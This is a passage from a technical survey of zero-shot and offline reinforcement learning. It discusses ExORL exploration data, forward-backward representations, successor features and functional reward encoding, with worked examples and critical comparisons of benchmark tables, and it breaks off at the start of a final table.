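Lambert and colleagues also found that dataset size predicted the final score better than the amount of reward in the data did. A strong effect of size is not very surprising, since their datasets ranged from 2,000 to 5 million transitions.

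The ExORL experiment tested whether data collected for one goal could be used to train policies for others. Data from an agent that had practised reaching one goal was often poor even for slightly different goals. Task-free data had an advantage for the point mass and the finger, but the advantage was much less clear for Reacher, the Cheetah and the Walker. The paper's explanation is that the designers of these environments had particular behaviours in mind, which reduces the need for varied exploration.

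### Is it the data or the algorithm?

The title of the ExORL paper, *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, is stronger than the paper's conclusion that generating data matters as much as improving algorithms. The weaker claim is preferable for several reasons.

Yarats and colleagues tuned the three conservative algorithms on data from an agent that was learning Cheetah Run, then applied the same settings to exploratory data. The right amount of conservatism depends on the data, so retuning might have narrowed TD3's lead. It probably would not have helped CQL much, because they had already chosen the weakest penalty in their search.

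The Walker results also suggest that the choice of learner matters. ExORL nearly solved Stand and Walk with a million transitions, whereas Explore2Offline's best scores were 627 and 456 with 5 million. The most obvious difference is that ExORL's best results came from TD3, while Explore2Offline used only CRR, which can do little more than copy the better recorded actions. The two studies also trained their explorers with different underlying algorithms, so the learner may not account for the whole gap.

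In 2026, Pratticò and colleagues repeated the ExORL procedure in small grid mazes and got a different ranking. Their hardest maze was a row of five rooms joined by a corridor, with 109 states in total. They compared CQL with DDPG, a simpler predecessor of TD3, on data from six collectors. These included CIC, a skill-based explorer, and their own method, ROVER, which trains a single policy to spread its time over the whole maze. Each policy either took the shortest route or never arrived, so the average scores reveal how many of the seven runs succeeded:

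| Data source | CQL, goal in room 4 | CQL, goal in room 5 | DDPG, goal in room 4 | DDPG, goal in room 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROVER | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| CIC | 7 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| RND, APT, SMM or random | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

CQL, the conservative algorithm, was the only one that solved the maze reliably, and it needed a particular kind of data. ROVER and CIC covered similar parts of the maze, but ROVER's data was densest near the start and along the corridors, while CIC's was more even. Pratticò and colleagues argue that CQL benefits from frequently repeated routes between start and goal, while DDPG benefits from even coverage. The mazes are tiny, DDPG lacks TD3's second Q-network, and the researchers were testing their own collector, but the result is still a clear counterexample to the idea that exploratory data makes conservatism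 unnecessary.

ExORL's environments are also simple enough for a million steps to cover much of them. The authors acknowledged this and named manipulation, larger state spaces and camera images as the obvious next tests. They said their datasets posed a significantly different challenge from existing benchmarks but were not better benchmarks.

Researchers have nevertheless adopted the datasets widely, particularly for zero-shot RL. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes using ExORL's RND data as standard practice in that field, and calls the data a "challenging low-quality regime". The data is low-quality because it contains no skilled behavior, but it has much better coverage than most real recordings would.

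### Collecting data for reuse since 2025

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly confirmed that exploration data helps, but has also shown that pure exploration is often not the best choice. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 31 tasks with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment and trains its policy inside that model. One agent trained online, and a second agent then learned from the first agent's complete record without collecting any data itself. The second agent usually did worse. Its policy learned to exploit mistakes in the model, much as Q-learning exploits overestimated values.

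Offline agents did better with data from an explorer that looked for disagreement between models, and on some tasks they matched an online agent trained on the task. Training only on the later, more skilled half of a recording made the results worse, because that half contained fewer kinds of mistakes. But on two difficult tasks, making a four-legged robot run and an arm pick up and place an object, pure exploration data was much worse than task-directed data because too much of it was irrelevant to the task.

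For the running robot, collecting data with equal weight on the task reward and the exploration reward worked better than using either alone. But the best weighting differed between tasks, and the method requires knowing the task in advance. If the task then changes, the data may not be enough to learn the new one, as when ExORL failed to get from running forwards to running backwards.

Chen and colleagues also found that letting the offline agent collect about 10 per cent of the data itself restored its performance to the level of the online agent. When the agent collected new data only after its model started making unusually large errors, it needed about 6 per cent on average.

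ExORL collects data without regard to the algorithm that will later use it. Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration*, argue that this separation wastes effort. They use a zero-shot learner with task vectors and train several copies of part of its network. They then look for the task vector whose Q-values the copies disagree on most, and collect data with the policy for that vector. On 15 control tasks, this generally reached good scores with fewer environment steps than collecting with random task vectors. The advantage was small on the Cheetah, where random task vectors already worked well. The data is tailored to one learner's uncertainties, and the study did not test whether it would be as useful to a different algorithm.

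Exploration can also fail by staying too close to what the agent already does. Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, trained a zero-shot method on a simulated four-legged robot and found that random task vectors produced less and less varied data. Their alternative estimates how often the robot has reached each velocity or body angle and directs the robot toward the rare ones. It had the best average score on 17 velocity-tracking tasks, mainly because it did well at high speeds. It did worse than simpler methods on small tilts of the body because it explored extreme positions more.

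This method relies on more prior knowledge than ExORL's collectors do. Hu and colleagues chose which quantities to explore (velocity for the walking tasks, orientation for the tilting tasks), added a reward for natural movement, and discarded recordings of falls in the walking experiments. These choices make the data more useful for the tasks they expected, but they warn that their policies would perform poorly on tasks far outside the data.

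Jeen warns that running an exploration algorithm like RND in a real setting could be expensive, slow or dangerous. Random commands are simpler, but Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *120 Minutes and a Laptop* that the kind of randomness matters a great deal. They let a four-legged robot wander around an office for an hour at a time, with a sensor that stopped it before it hit anything, and trained the same offline algorithm, a version of TD3+BC, on each recording.

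With white noise, in which each command is independent of the last, the robot covered little ground, and the trained policy reached its goals 15 per cent of the time. Pink noise changes more slowly, so the robot kept going in one direction for longer, and success rose to 30 per cent. Ordinary pink noise rarely produces commands near full speed. Rescaling it so that all speeds were equally likely raised success to 43 per cent, and a second hour of such data raised it to 88 per cent.

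## Forward-backward representations tested on ExORL data

ExORL trained a new policy for every reward, whereas a zero-shot method trains once and must then handle any reward. It cannot train a separate policy for every possible reward in advance, so it has to exploit what the policies have in common. Touati and Ollivier (2021) introduced one of the best-known attempts, the forward-backward (FB) representation, in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*.

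### Counting future visits

FB starts by separating where a policy takes the agent from how much reward the agent collects there. The successor measure of a policy records how much time the agent will spend in each state, with later visits discounted. If the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy, the successor measure is

M(s, a, s′) = Σ γᵗ · P(the agent is in s′ after t + 1 steps),

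where the sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

Consider a corridor with states A, B and C and a policy that moves right until it reaches C, then stays there. With a discount of 0.9, moving right from A gives B a weight of 1, because the agent visits B only once, after one step. C gets a weight of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9.

The Q-value is then the reward in each state multiplied by the weight of that state:

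Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) · r(s′)

If the reward is 2 at B and 0.5 at C, moving right from A is worth 2 + 9 × 0.5 = 6.5. If the reward is −5 at B and 0.1 at C, it is worth −5 + 9 × 0.1 = −4.1. The weights on B and C stay the same, so evaluating the policy under a new reward takes no learning.

Finding the best policy is harder. Under the second reward, an agent that could wait in A would do better by waiting, but waiting is a different policy with its own successor measure. On a grid of 100 cells with four actions, each policy's successor measure has 40,000 entries, and there are 4¹⁰⁰ policies that pick one action per cell.

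### Splitting the successor measure in two

FB compresses all these tables into two neural networks. The forward network takes a state, an action and a task vector z and outputs d numbers, F(s, a, z). The backward network takes a state and outputs d numbers, B(s′). Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results gives an estimate of the successor measure:

M_z(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) · ρ(s′)

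M_z is the successor measure of the policy π_z for the task vector z, and ρ(s′) is the frequency of s′ in the dataset. Touati and Ollivier describe F as a representation of a state's future and B as a representation of the ways to reach a state.

Putting this estimate into the formula for Q gives

Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · [Σ ρ(s′) · B(s′) · r(s′)].

The part in brackets, written z_r, is the average of r(s)B(s) over the dataset. It does not depend on the current state, the action or the policy, so the Q-value of any policy π_z under the reward r is F(s, a, z) · z_r.

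FB defines π_z as the policy that always takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. When z = z_r, F(s, a, z) · z is also the policy's own Q-value under r. A policy that always takes the best action according to its own Q-values cannot be improved, so this policy is optimal for r. If F and B are exact, this holds for every bounded reward.

The recipe for a new task follows directly:

1. Take some states from the dataset and label them with the new reward.
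2. Multiply B(s) by the reward r(s) for each state and average the results to get z.
3. Run the policy π_z.

Some tasks do not need labelled states. For reaching a goal g, z is B(g). For reaching g while avoiding certain states, z is B(g) minus a multiple of those states' B vectors. For reaching the nearer of two goals, z is the sum of their B vectors. Touati and Ollivier showed examples of successful routes for the last two kinds of task in mazes, with a simulated robot arm and in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, but their quantitative comparisons covered only reaching single goals.

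### Training without rewards

F and B can learn from recorded transitions because the successor measure has its own Bellman equation. The discounted time the agent will spend in s′ equals the chance of arriving there on the next step, plus γ times the time it will spend there from then on. Suppose the data contain a transition from s to s₁, and s′ is another state drawn at random from the dataset. Then F(s, a, z) · B(s′) should equal

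P(s′ | s, a) / ρ(s′) + γ F(s₁, π_z(s₁), z) · B(s′).

The first term causes trouble in a continuous space, because a randomly drawn s′ will almost never be exactly the state the agent reached. Expanding the squared error removes the problem. Let X be F(s, a, z) · B(s′) minus the discounted term. Then

(X − P/ρ)² = X² − 2X · P/ρ + (P/ρ)².

The last term does not depend on the networks, so training can ignore it. In the middle term, averaging over states drawn from ρ cancels the division by ρ and leaves an average over states the agent actually reached. The loss is therefore

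average of [F(s, a, z) · B(s′) − γ F̄(s₁, π_z(s₁), z) · B̄(s′)]² − 2 × average of F(s, a, z) · B(s₁),

where the bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks that each training step treats as fixed. Minimising the loss raises the estimate for the state the agent really reached, while the squared term keeps the estimates for all other states consistent from one step to the next.

Every transition arrives somewhere, so every transition is informative, whereas a goal-reaching reward is 0 at nearly all of them.

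An extra loss keeps the scale of B fixed, because otherwise F could double while B halved without changing their product. Training also needs task vectors z. In later experiments, half of these were random directions and half were the B vectors of random states in the dataset. Choosing a random z amounts to making up a reward, which is why Di Ventura and colleagues class FB as pseudo reward-free. The action π_z(s₁) may not appear in the data, so FB is also prone to overestimating values, especially on small datasets.

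### Successor features and a cycle of eight states

Successor features are an older approach that also trains once. The designer first chooses d features φ(s), numbers that describe a state. The successor features ψ(s, a) of a policy are the discounted sum of the features the agent will encounter. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, r(s) = φ(s) · w, then the Q-value is ψ(s, a) · w, and by the same argument as for FB, the method yields an optimal policy for every w. At test time, a linear regression of the labelled rewards on the features gives w.

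The features determine which rewards the method can handle. If a walker's features are its forward speed and the height of its torso, the method can optimise any weighted mix of the two. It cannot represent a reward for moving at exactly 2 metres per second, because no weighted sum of speed and height peaks at that speed. A separate feature for each state would cover every reward, but this is impossible in a continuous space.

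*Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2023) shows that far fewer features can be enough, using a cycle of n states in which the agent can move one step left or right. The two features of state s are the cosine and sine of 2πs/n, its coordinates on a circle. With eight states, state 3 is at 135 degrees, so the task vector for reaching it is (−0.707, 0.707). The last row of the table shows the reward that this vector represents.

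| State | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 1 | 0.707 | 0 | −0.707 | −1 | −0.707 | 0 | 0.707 |
| Sine | 0 | 0.707 | 1 | 0.707 | 0 | −0.707 | −1 | −0.707 |
| φ(s) · z | −0.707 | 0 | 0.707 | 1 | 0.707 | 0 | −0.707 | −1 |

The reward for reaching state 3 should be 1 there and 0 elsewhere, but two features cannot reproduce this. They produce a reward that peaks at state 3 and falls smoothly on either side, so an agent that moves toward higher reward takes the shortest path to the goal from anywhere on the cycle. Regression on evenly spread data gives a vector a quarter as long, (−0.177, 0.177), which leads to the same policy because it points in the same direction.

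The same method works in more dimensions. On a grid whose edges wrap around, a sine and a cosine for each direction are enough, so four features can work for all 10,000 goals on a 100-by-100 grid.

Plain (x, y) coordinates also describe every position perfectly, but they do not work as features. A weighted sum ax + by increases steadily in one direction, so it is always highest at an edge of the room. A policy that follows it will go to a wall or a corner, even when the goal is in the middle.

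Touati and colleagues saw this failure in a maze with four rooms. They trained one set of features as an autoencoder, a network that compresses the state and then reconstructs it. On RND data, these features scored 4 out of 1,000, whereas FB scored 710. They suggest that an autoencoder can reconstruct the state perfectly by keeping the coordinates, so its training doesn't push it to learn anything else.

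### Why a short list of numbers can be enough

The sine and cosine are the simplest Laplacian features. A network learns such features by giving consecutive states similar values while keeping the features distinct across the dataset. The features change slowly along the routes an agent can take, so two points on opposite sides of a wall can have very different values even when their coordinates are close.

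They also explain that FB compresses the successor measure and not the one-step transition probabilities because one step changes very little in most physical systems. On a cycle of 100 states with random moves, the strengths of the first, second and tenth wave patterns in the one-step transitions are 0.998, 0.992 and 0.81, so no small set of patterns stands out. In the successor measure with a discount close to 1, these strengths are about 507, 127 and 5. A few slow patterns dominate, so a short list of numbers can capture most of them.

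Smaller representations lose detail. In a small maze with four rooms, Touati and Ollivier found that a 25-number representation blurred the goal, and the agent often stopped right next to it. A 75-number representation was much sharper.

### Eleven methods on three exploratory datasets

Touati and colleagues tested FB and ten versions of successor features that differed only in how they chose the features. The choices included features from an untrained random network, an autoencoder, and networks that predict the next state or the last action, as well as several kinds of slowly varying features.

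The 13 tasks came from four environments. Maze had one task, scored as an average over 20 goals, and Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped (a four-legged body with a 78-dimensional state) had four each. The training data came from three ExORL explorers: RND, APS and Proto. Each configuration ran with ten random seeds. One method, based on APS, could train only on the APS data.

Each trained model was used for every task in its environment. F and B each output a vector of 50 numbers, or 100 in the Maze. At test time, the researchers specified each task with 10,000 states labelled with rewards, except in the Maze, where they gave the model the goal directly. They tuned the settings by hand on the Walker with RND data and used nearly the same ones everywhere else. This avoided tuning each method to each task but may have favoured methods that happened to suit the Walker.

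The topline was offline TD3, trained separately for each task on the same data. Each method's score was divided by the topline's score for the same task and dataset. These percentages were averaged within each environment and then across environments, so the single Maze task counted as much as all four Walker tasks combined.

FB reached 81 per cent of the topline on average and 85 per cent on RND data. Laplacian features came second at 74 per cent. Only these two did consistently well, while the other methods did well in some environments and failed in others. For example, features trained to predict the last action beat FB on the Cheetah with APS data, averaging 688 against 583, but scored 8 in the Maze and averaged 153 on the Quadruped.

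The experiments also included a method trained only to reach goals, which was extended to other rewards by averaging its goal vectors. On RND data it reached 84 per cent of the topline in the Maze and 62 per cent on the Quadruped, but only 17 per cent on the Walker and 2 per cent on the Cheetah. FB does better on the Walker and Cheetah because it learns how often a policy visits every state, not just its goal.

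### What a percentage of the topline hides

The raw scores, averaged here over the tasks in each environment, show how good the policies were in absolute terms:

| Environment | FB, RND data | FB, APS data | FB, Proto data | Laplacian, RND data | Laplacian, APS data | Laplacian, Proto data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 710 | 410 | 326 | 707 | 432 | 571 |
| Walker | 654 | 600 | 666 | 613 | 506 | 662 |
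| Cheetah | 513 | 583 | 504 | 242 | 564 | 452 |
| Quadruped | 606 | 690 | 222 | 505 | 674 | 167 |

On the Quadruped, FB's score with Proto data was about a third of its score with APS data. Offline TD3 also did badly on all four Quadruped tasks with Proto data, even though it was trained with the task rewards, so the dataset was probably the cause. Dividing by such a low topline gives even a weak policy a respectable normalized score. Touati and colleagues point out that this also distorted the ranking on Proto data, where next-state prediction came near the top mainly because of its Quadruped results. Its average Quadruped score was only 280.

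FB's performance also varied widely between tasks, which the average does not show. FB scored between 742 and 981 on Cheetah Walk and Cheetah Walk Backward, but only between 210 and 267 on Cheetah Run. ExORL's own policies had also done poorly at running. Training a single model for all rewards does not add the missing behaviour to the data.

The Quadruped results also call for caution. With RND data, successor features built on an untrained random network averaged 685, more than FB's 606, so a good score there is weak evidence that a method has learned useful features.

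The researchers acknowledged that the environments were all deterministic and fairly small. The tests were also not strictly zero-shot, because each task was specified by 10,000 labelled states. Touati and colleagues call this few-shot and reserve "truly zero-shot" for rewards given as a formula.

### How many rewards fit into d numbers

FB's proof covers every reward only if F and B reproduce the successor measure exactly. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) showed in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that this requires d to be at least the number of state-action pairs. In a 100-cell grid with four actions, d would need to be at least 400, and in a continuous environment it would need to be infinite.

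With a finite d, FB guarantees an optimal policy only for rewards that are weighted sums of the d outputs of B. If d is 50, these rewards form a 50-dimensional family, however many states there are. Successor features have the same limit with φ in place of B, but FB learns its own features, so d can be increased without anyone designing more.

FB and successor features lose information when they compress rewards outside the family into z. In the eight-state cycle, if the agent earns 1 in states 0 and 4, the feature vectors of those states, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), sum to zero. The task vector is then zero, so the method cannot rank the actions, although the best policy is to go to the nearer of the two states. Adding the cosine and sine of twice the angle as features fixes this, because the new cosine is 1 at both rewarded states and lower everywhere else. More dimensions thus allow more kinds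 of reward, starting with smooth ones and then adding finer detail.

The method can also do better in practice than the guarantee implies. The rewards for reaching each of the eight states span eight dimensions, yet two features handle all of them. Good behaviour often requires only choosing the right direction at each state, so a reward that the features reproduce badly may still lead to the best policy.

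Touati and Ollivier proved that an imperfect model loses at most 3ε/(1 − γ) in discounted return when rewards are no larger than 1 and the average error in estimating M/ρ is ε. Most of the 2023 experiments used a discount of 0.98, which makes this bound 150ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discounted return cannot exceed 50, so the bound is informative only when ε is below one third. Since M/ρ averages 50, this requires an average error under 0.7 per cent. Zheng and colleagues add that for any d below the number of state-action pairs, the error in the optimal Q-values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards.

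Prior knowledge can reduce this limit. If the reward will depend only on certain quantities, B can take just those as input while F still takes the full state. In Ms. Pac-Man, F received the screen and B received only the player's position. The model then had to predict only future positions instead of future screens, and it could represent any reward that depended on position, including nonlinear ones.

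Di Ventura and colleagues compared these trade-offs in a four-room grid of 104 cells, small enough to calculate every error exactly. Successor features lost accuracy when the features could not express the reward, but this loss vanished as the number of features grew. FB avoided this error but lost accuracy because its two factors could not reproduce the successor measure exactly. That error also shrank as d grew, while the error in fitting the networks increased. The methods had similar total errors.

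Choosing features separately from the successor features built on them has been called "the curse of φ", because features trained for one purpose may not suit that later use. TD-JEPA, a 2025 method, reduces this mismatch by training the features and successor features with a single objective.

### Does the training settle down?

F, B and the policies all change together during training. The policy π_z depends on F, but F is supposed to describe the future under π_z. When an ordinary Bellman update evaluates a fixed policy, each round reduces the gap between any two estimates by at least a factor of γ, so the estimates converge. Zheng and colleagues proved that FB's update does not have this property, so the usual convergence proof does not apply, though FB may still converge.

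In a convergence test on an environment with three states and three actions, where the right answers can be computed, FB's estimates of the successor measure still had an error of 0.04 after 100,000 training steps. FB's Q-values also did not fully reflect the fact that the optimal policy stays the same when every reward doubles or when a constant is added to all of them.

The proposed alternative, one-step FB, learns the successor measure of the recorded behaviour only. This removes the circularity, because the recorded behaviour never changes. The method then improves on that behaviour once for each task vector. In the three-state environment, its errors against the recorded behaviour's successor measure fell below one ten-millionth. However, a single improvement step does not guarantee an optimal policy, even with perfect training.

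On four tasks per environment from ExORL, one-step FB still did better than FB in three environments out of four:

| Environment | FB | One-step FB | TD-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 400 | 379 | 316 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 185 |
| Quadruped | 246 | 645 | 461 |
| Jaco arm | 10 | 22 | 13 |

Both FB methods had low scores on goal-reaching tasks from OGBench, including AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged ant has to cross a maze. The result on ExORL suggests that some of its tasks need little more than one improvement on the explorer's behaviour, which would make them a weak test of whether a method can find long sequences of good actions.

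FB's scores also differ widely between implementations. Zheng and colleagues measured 246 on the Quadruped, while the 2023 comparison reported 606 with RND data and 690 with APS data. Zheng and colleagues wrote all the methods from scratch because earlier papers had reported inconsistent results on the same benchmarks. The difference between the two FB implementations is larger than most differences between methods, so a small gap in any single table is weak evidence that one method is better.

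### Objectives that are not sums of rewards

Some objectives cannot be written as a reward for each state and action, because the value of visiting a state depends on where else the agent goes. Examples are visiting as many different states as possible and matching the range of behaviour in a set of demonstrations. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf et al., 2026) extends FB to such objectives.

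They illustrate the problem with one state and two actions. If the objective is to use both actions equally often, the best policy is to choose between them at random with equal probability. FB's policies always take an action with the highest Q-value, so they take the same action every time if its Q-value is higher, and nothing makes them choose evenly if the Q-values are equal. This doesn't matter for ordinary rewards, because they always have an optimal deterministic policy.

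Soft FB adds a bonus for randomness when training each policy. The bonus shrinks as the length of the task vector increases from 0 to 1. A vector of length 0 gives a completely random policy, and vectors with lengths close to 1 give policies with almost as little randomness as those of ordinary FB. Bagatella and colleagues proved that, with exact training and enough capacity, the resulting set of policies contains one arbitrarily close to the best for any objective that is a differentiable function of how often the agent takes each action in each state.

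The theorem establishes that a good policy exists but not which task vector produces it, so soft FB has to search. In the experiments, it drew 1,024 random task vectors, estimated how well each policy would meet the objective and chose the best. Adding a generative model that predicts which states a policy will visit made the estimates more accurate, but training this model takes more computation. Because the search examines many policies, soft FB falls outside Di Ventura and colleagues' strictest definition of zero-shot RL, under which the computation needed to extract a policy must not grow with the number of behaviours the model has learned.

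In a toy environment where the agent chooses a point on a plane and stays there, FB and soft FB both scored 0.99 on ordinary rewards when they used the generative model. On pure exploration, soft FB scored 0.90 and FB scored 0.37. On a task with a constraint, soft FB scored 0.65 and FB scored 0, although soft FB's result varied widely across its three runs.

On ExORL data, soft FB matched FB on the standard tasks when the randomness bonus was small and did better on the Quadruped. It also spread its behaviour clearly more widely over combinations of states and actions. On the Walker, its entropy, a measure of this spread, was 18.0 against 9.9 for FB. For states alone, the gap was much smaller, at 14.0 against 12.6, so much of the gain came from varying the actions rather than reaching new states.

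## Functional reward encoding and the gap between goals and structured rewards

Forward-backward (FB) representations and successor features describe a task as a weighted sum of learned features, while goal-reaching methods describe it as a state to reach. Each description suits some tasks but misrepresents others. In 2024, Frans and colleagues proposed functional reward encoding (FRE) to cover both.

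### What a goal cannot express

A goal-conditioned policy takes as input the current state and the state it should reach. Di Ventura and colleagues point out that the space of tasks is therefore the space of states. A state of the Cheetah is a list of 17 positions and velocities, so a goal fixes a whole posture as well as a speed. The Cheetah can be running at 2 metres per second in any posture of a stride, so no single goal state defines that task.

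The objective is also wrong, because a goal-reaching policy learns to arrive as soon as possible, regardless of what happens afterwards. Suppose the Cheetah can lunge to the right speed and posture at the first step but then falls over. It can also accelerate properly, which takes three steps but lets it hold the speed. The lunge is better for the goal-reaching task. But if every step at the target speed earns 1 and the discount factor is 0.98, the lunge has a return of 1 and accelerating properly has a return of 0.98² / 0.02, or about 48.

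A user could give the policy a new goal at every time step of a stride, but they would have to know the stride already. This is why the goal-only method in the 2023 comparison by Touati and colleagues reached 2 per cent of the topline on the Cheetah.

### What a weighted sum blurs

Linear methods have the opposite problem, because a few smooth features spread the reward for a single-state goal over nearby states. This did no harm on the cycle of eight states, but in a larger environment the same number of features gives a much flatter reward.

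On a cycle of 100 states whose features are a constant and the slowest sine and cosine waves, the best approximation of a goal reward with 5 features gives a state five steps from the goal 90 per cent of the reward it gives the goal. The figure falls to 57 per cent with 11 features and 12 per cent with 51. Two dimensions require more features. On a 100-by-100 grid whose edges wrap around, 49 features, about the typical size of a task vector in this field, amount to only seven per direction, and a state five steps from the goal gets 81 per cent of the goal's reward.

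A perfect learner would still reach the point of highest reward, but a real learner's Q-values contain errors. Hovering near the goal loses so little reward that these errors can hide the difference between hovering and reaching it.

The policy also trains on the blurred reward because, as *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) explains, these methods draw a task vector and then have to simulate the reward it represents.

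### How functional reward encoding works

FRE also turns a reward into a list of numbers, z, but it does not assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features. An encoder first learns to summarise random rewards, and a policy then learns to maximise them. The random rewards come from three families in equal shares:

- **Goals:** the agent receives −1 at every step until it arrives. Half of the goals are later states from the same trajectory, 30 per cent are random states from the dataset, and the rest are the current state.
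- **Linear functions of the state:** each state variable gets a random weight between −1 and 1, which then has a 90 per cent chance of becoming zero. Most of these rewards depend on only a few variables.
- **Small neural networks:** each has 32 hidden units and random weights, and its output stays between −1 and 1.

Goal rewards change sharply at the goal, linear rewards vary smoothly across states, and neural network rewards fall in between. Rewards with no pattern would be useless for training, because if each state's reward were drawn independently, no number of examples would help predict the rewards of the remaining states.

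For each random reward, the encoder receives 32 states from the dataset with their rewards. It is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, but it ignores the order of the examples and treats them as a set. It outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve, and FRE draws z from that curve. A second network, the decoder, receives z and a state that was not among the 32, and predicts the reward there. The two networks train together to minimise

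average of [decoder(s, z) − r(s)]² over 8 other states + 0.01 × (divergence of the bell curve from a standard one).

The second term limits how much information z can carry, so the encoder has to keep what helps predict the rewards of other states and drop the rest. But the code describes a reward function's values, not the behaviour that maximises them, so two reward functions with the same best policy can get different codes.

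FRE freezes the encoder once its error has settled, so the meaning of z no longer changes. In the maze experiments this happens after 150,000 steps, and the policy then trains for another 850,000. Each policy training step draws new rewards, encodes them, and updates Q-values and a policy that both take z as an input. These updates use the random reward rather than the decoder's prediction of it. A goal therefore stays a single rewarded state throughout training, which is the main difference from a linear method.

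The learner is implicit Q-learning (IQL), a conservative algorithm that avoids evaluating actions missing from the data. IQL replaces the Bellman update's maximum over all actions with a high expectile of the values of recorded actions. A high expectile is an average that gives extra weight to the values above it. If four recorded actions in a state are worth 0, 0, 0 and 10, their average is 2.5, but their 0.9 expectile is 7.5. The estimate is therefore closer to the value of the best recorded action, and untried actions cannot inflate it.

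At test time, the user labels 32 states with the new reward, the encoder produces z, and the policy runs without further training. If the task is to reach a goal and 1 per cent of the dataset's states count as being at the goal, a random sample of 32 will include none of them 72 per cent of the time. Frans and colleagues make sure that at least one of the examples is the goal state. This is reasonable when the user knows the goal, but it means the examples are not a random sample.

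### Scores by type of task

Frans and colleagues tested FRE in three environments. In AntMaze, the data are recordings of a simulated eight-jointed ant walking through a large maze. The test tasks were reaching goals, moving in a given direction, collecting a reward that a noise generator had spread over the maze, and following three paths. The ExORL tests used exploratory data from the Walker and the Cheetah, and the tasks were reaching five goal states per body and earning the standard velocity rewards. In Kitchen, a robot hand had seven tasks, such as opening a microwave.

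Frans and colleagues compared FRE with FB, successor features (SF) built on curiosity features, and GC-IQL, a goal-reaching method that uses the same base algorithm as FRE. They also tested OPAL, which learns skills by imitating stretches of the recordings. Because OPAL cannot take a new reward as input, they let it try ten skills in the real environment and kept the best. All scores range from 0 to 100 and are averages over five training runs.

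| Task | FRE | FB | SF | GC-IQL | OPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, goals | 48.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 40.0 | 19.4 |
| AntMaze, directions | 55.2 | 4.8 | 6.5 | n/a | 39.4 |
| AntMaze, noise reward | 21.3 | 9.7 | 8.5 | n/a | 27.3 |
| AntMaze, loop | 67.2 | 46.6 | 13.6 | n/a | 44.4 |
| AntMaze, edges | 60.0 | 23.5 | 2.2 | n/a | 85.0 |
| AntMaze, central corridor | 64.4 | 70.3 | 39.4 | n/a | 58.1 |
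| ExORL, Walker goals | 94 | 58 | 100 | 92 | 88 |
| ExORL, Cheetah goals | 58 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| ExORL, Walker velocity | 34 | 64 | 38 | n/a | 8 |
| ExORL, Cheetah velocity | 20 | 51 | 25 | n/a | 17 |
| Kitchen | 66 | 3 | 1 | 59 | 26 |
| Average of the three environments | 57 | 24 | 18 | n/a | 33 |

The table does not support Frans and colleagues' conclusion that FRE was the "first method to consistently solve tasks across the board". FRE scored roughly half as much as FB on Walker velocity and less than half as much on Cheetah velocity, which are the most familiar structured rewards in the field. It also scored 58 on Cheetah goals, compared with 100 for GC-IQL.

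This pattern doesn't show in the averages. FRE's ExORL total is 51.5 and FB's is 43.4, with spreads across runs of 6.3 and 9.1, so the two ranges overlap. By task type, FRE scored 76 to FB's 30 on goals, while FB scored 58 to FRE's 27 on velocities. The overall average also gives Kitchen, where FB scored 3, as much weight as all six AntMaze tasks together. Without Kitchen, FRE's lead in that average shrinks from 33 points to about 18.

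Differences in set-up make it hard to say what caused the gaps. FB and SF ran on DDPG, which has no conservatism, while FRE ran on IQL, and this difference could matter more than how each method encodes rewards. In the ExORL experiments, plain TD3 usually beat conservative learners on exploratory data, while conservative learners did better on recordings of task-trained agents. FRE beat FB by the widest margins in AntMaze and Kitchen, where the recordings are purposeful, and lost on velocity tasks in exploratory data. However, FRE also won on the ExORL goals, which does not fit this explanation.

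The methods also received different amounts of information. FB and SF had 5,120 labelled states per task, in line with earlier work, while FRE had only 32. But 32 random states from an exploring Cheetah may include very few fast ones, and a larger sample might have improved FRE's velocity scores. Frans and colleagues did give FRE some help on those tasks by adding the physical quantities that the rewards depend on, such as torso height and forward speed, to the encoder's input. OPAL was the only method given ten trial runs, and it still finished behind FRE on average, although it won on the edges path and the noise reward.

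The comparison with GC-IQL is the cleanest because the two methods share a codebase, a network structure and a base algorithm. FRE roughly matched GC-IQL, the goal specialist, in AntMaze, Kitchen and on the Walker, and it also accepts rewards that a goal cannot express. Training on a mixture of rewards therefore did little harm to performance on most goal tasks, except on the Cheetah. FRE also succeeded at both direction and goal tasks in AntMaze, which is solid evidence that one policy can handle both.

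FB can reach goals in AntMaze, despite its score of 0.0 in the 2024 test. In *TD-JEPA*, Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues (2025) trained FB on newer AntMaze recordings with a deeper network and a penalty for straying from the recorded actions, and it reached its goals 37 to 73 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset. With the same penalty but without the extra layers, its scores ranged from 8 to 45. These results are not directly comparable with the 2024 score because the mazes and recordings differ, but they show how much FB's performance on goals depends on implementation.

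### How much the training rewards matter

FRE can only be as general as the random rewards it practises on. Frans and colleagues tested this by training versions of FRE on different combinations of the three families, with the same training budget each time. These are the AntMaze scores, with the three path tasks averaged:

| Training rewards | Goals | Directions | Noise reward | Paths | Average |
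|---|---|---|---|---|---|
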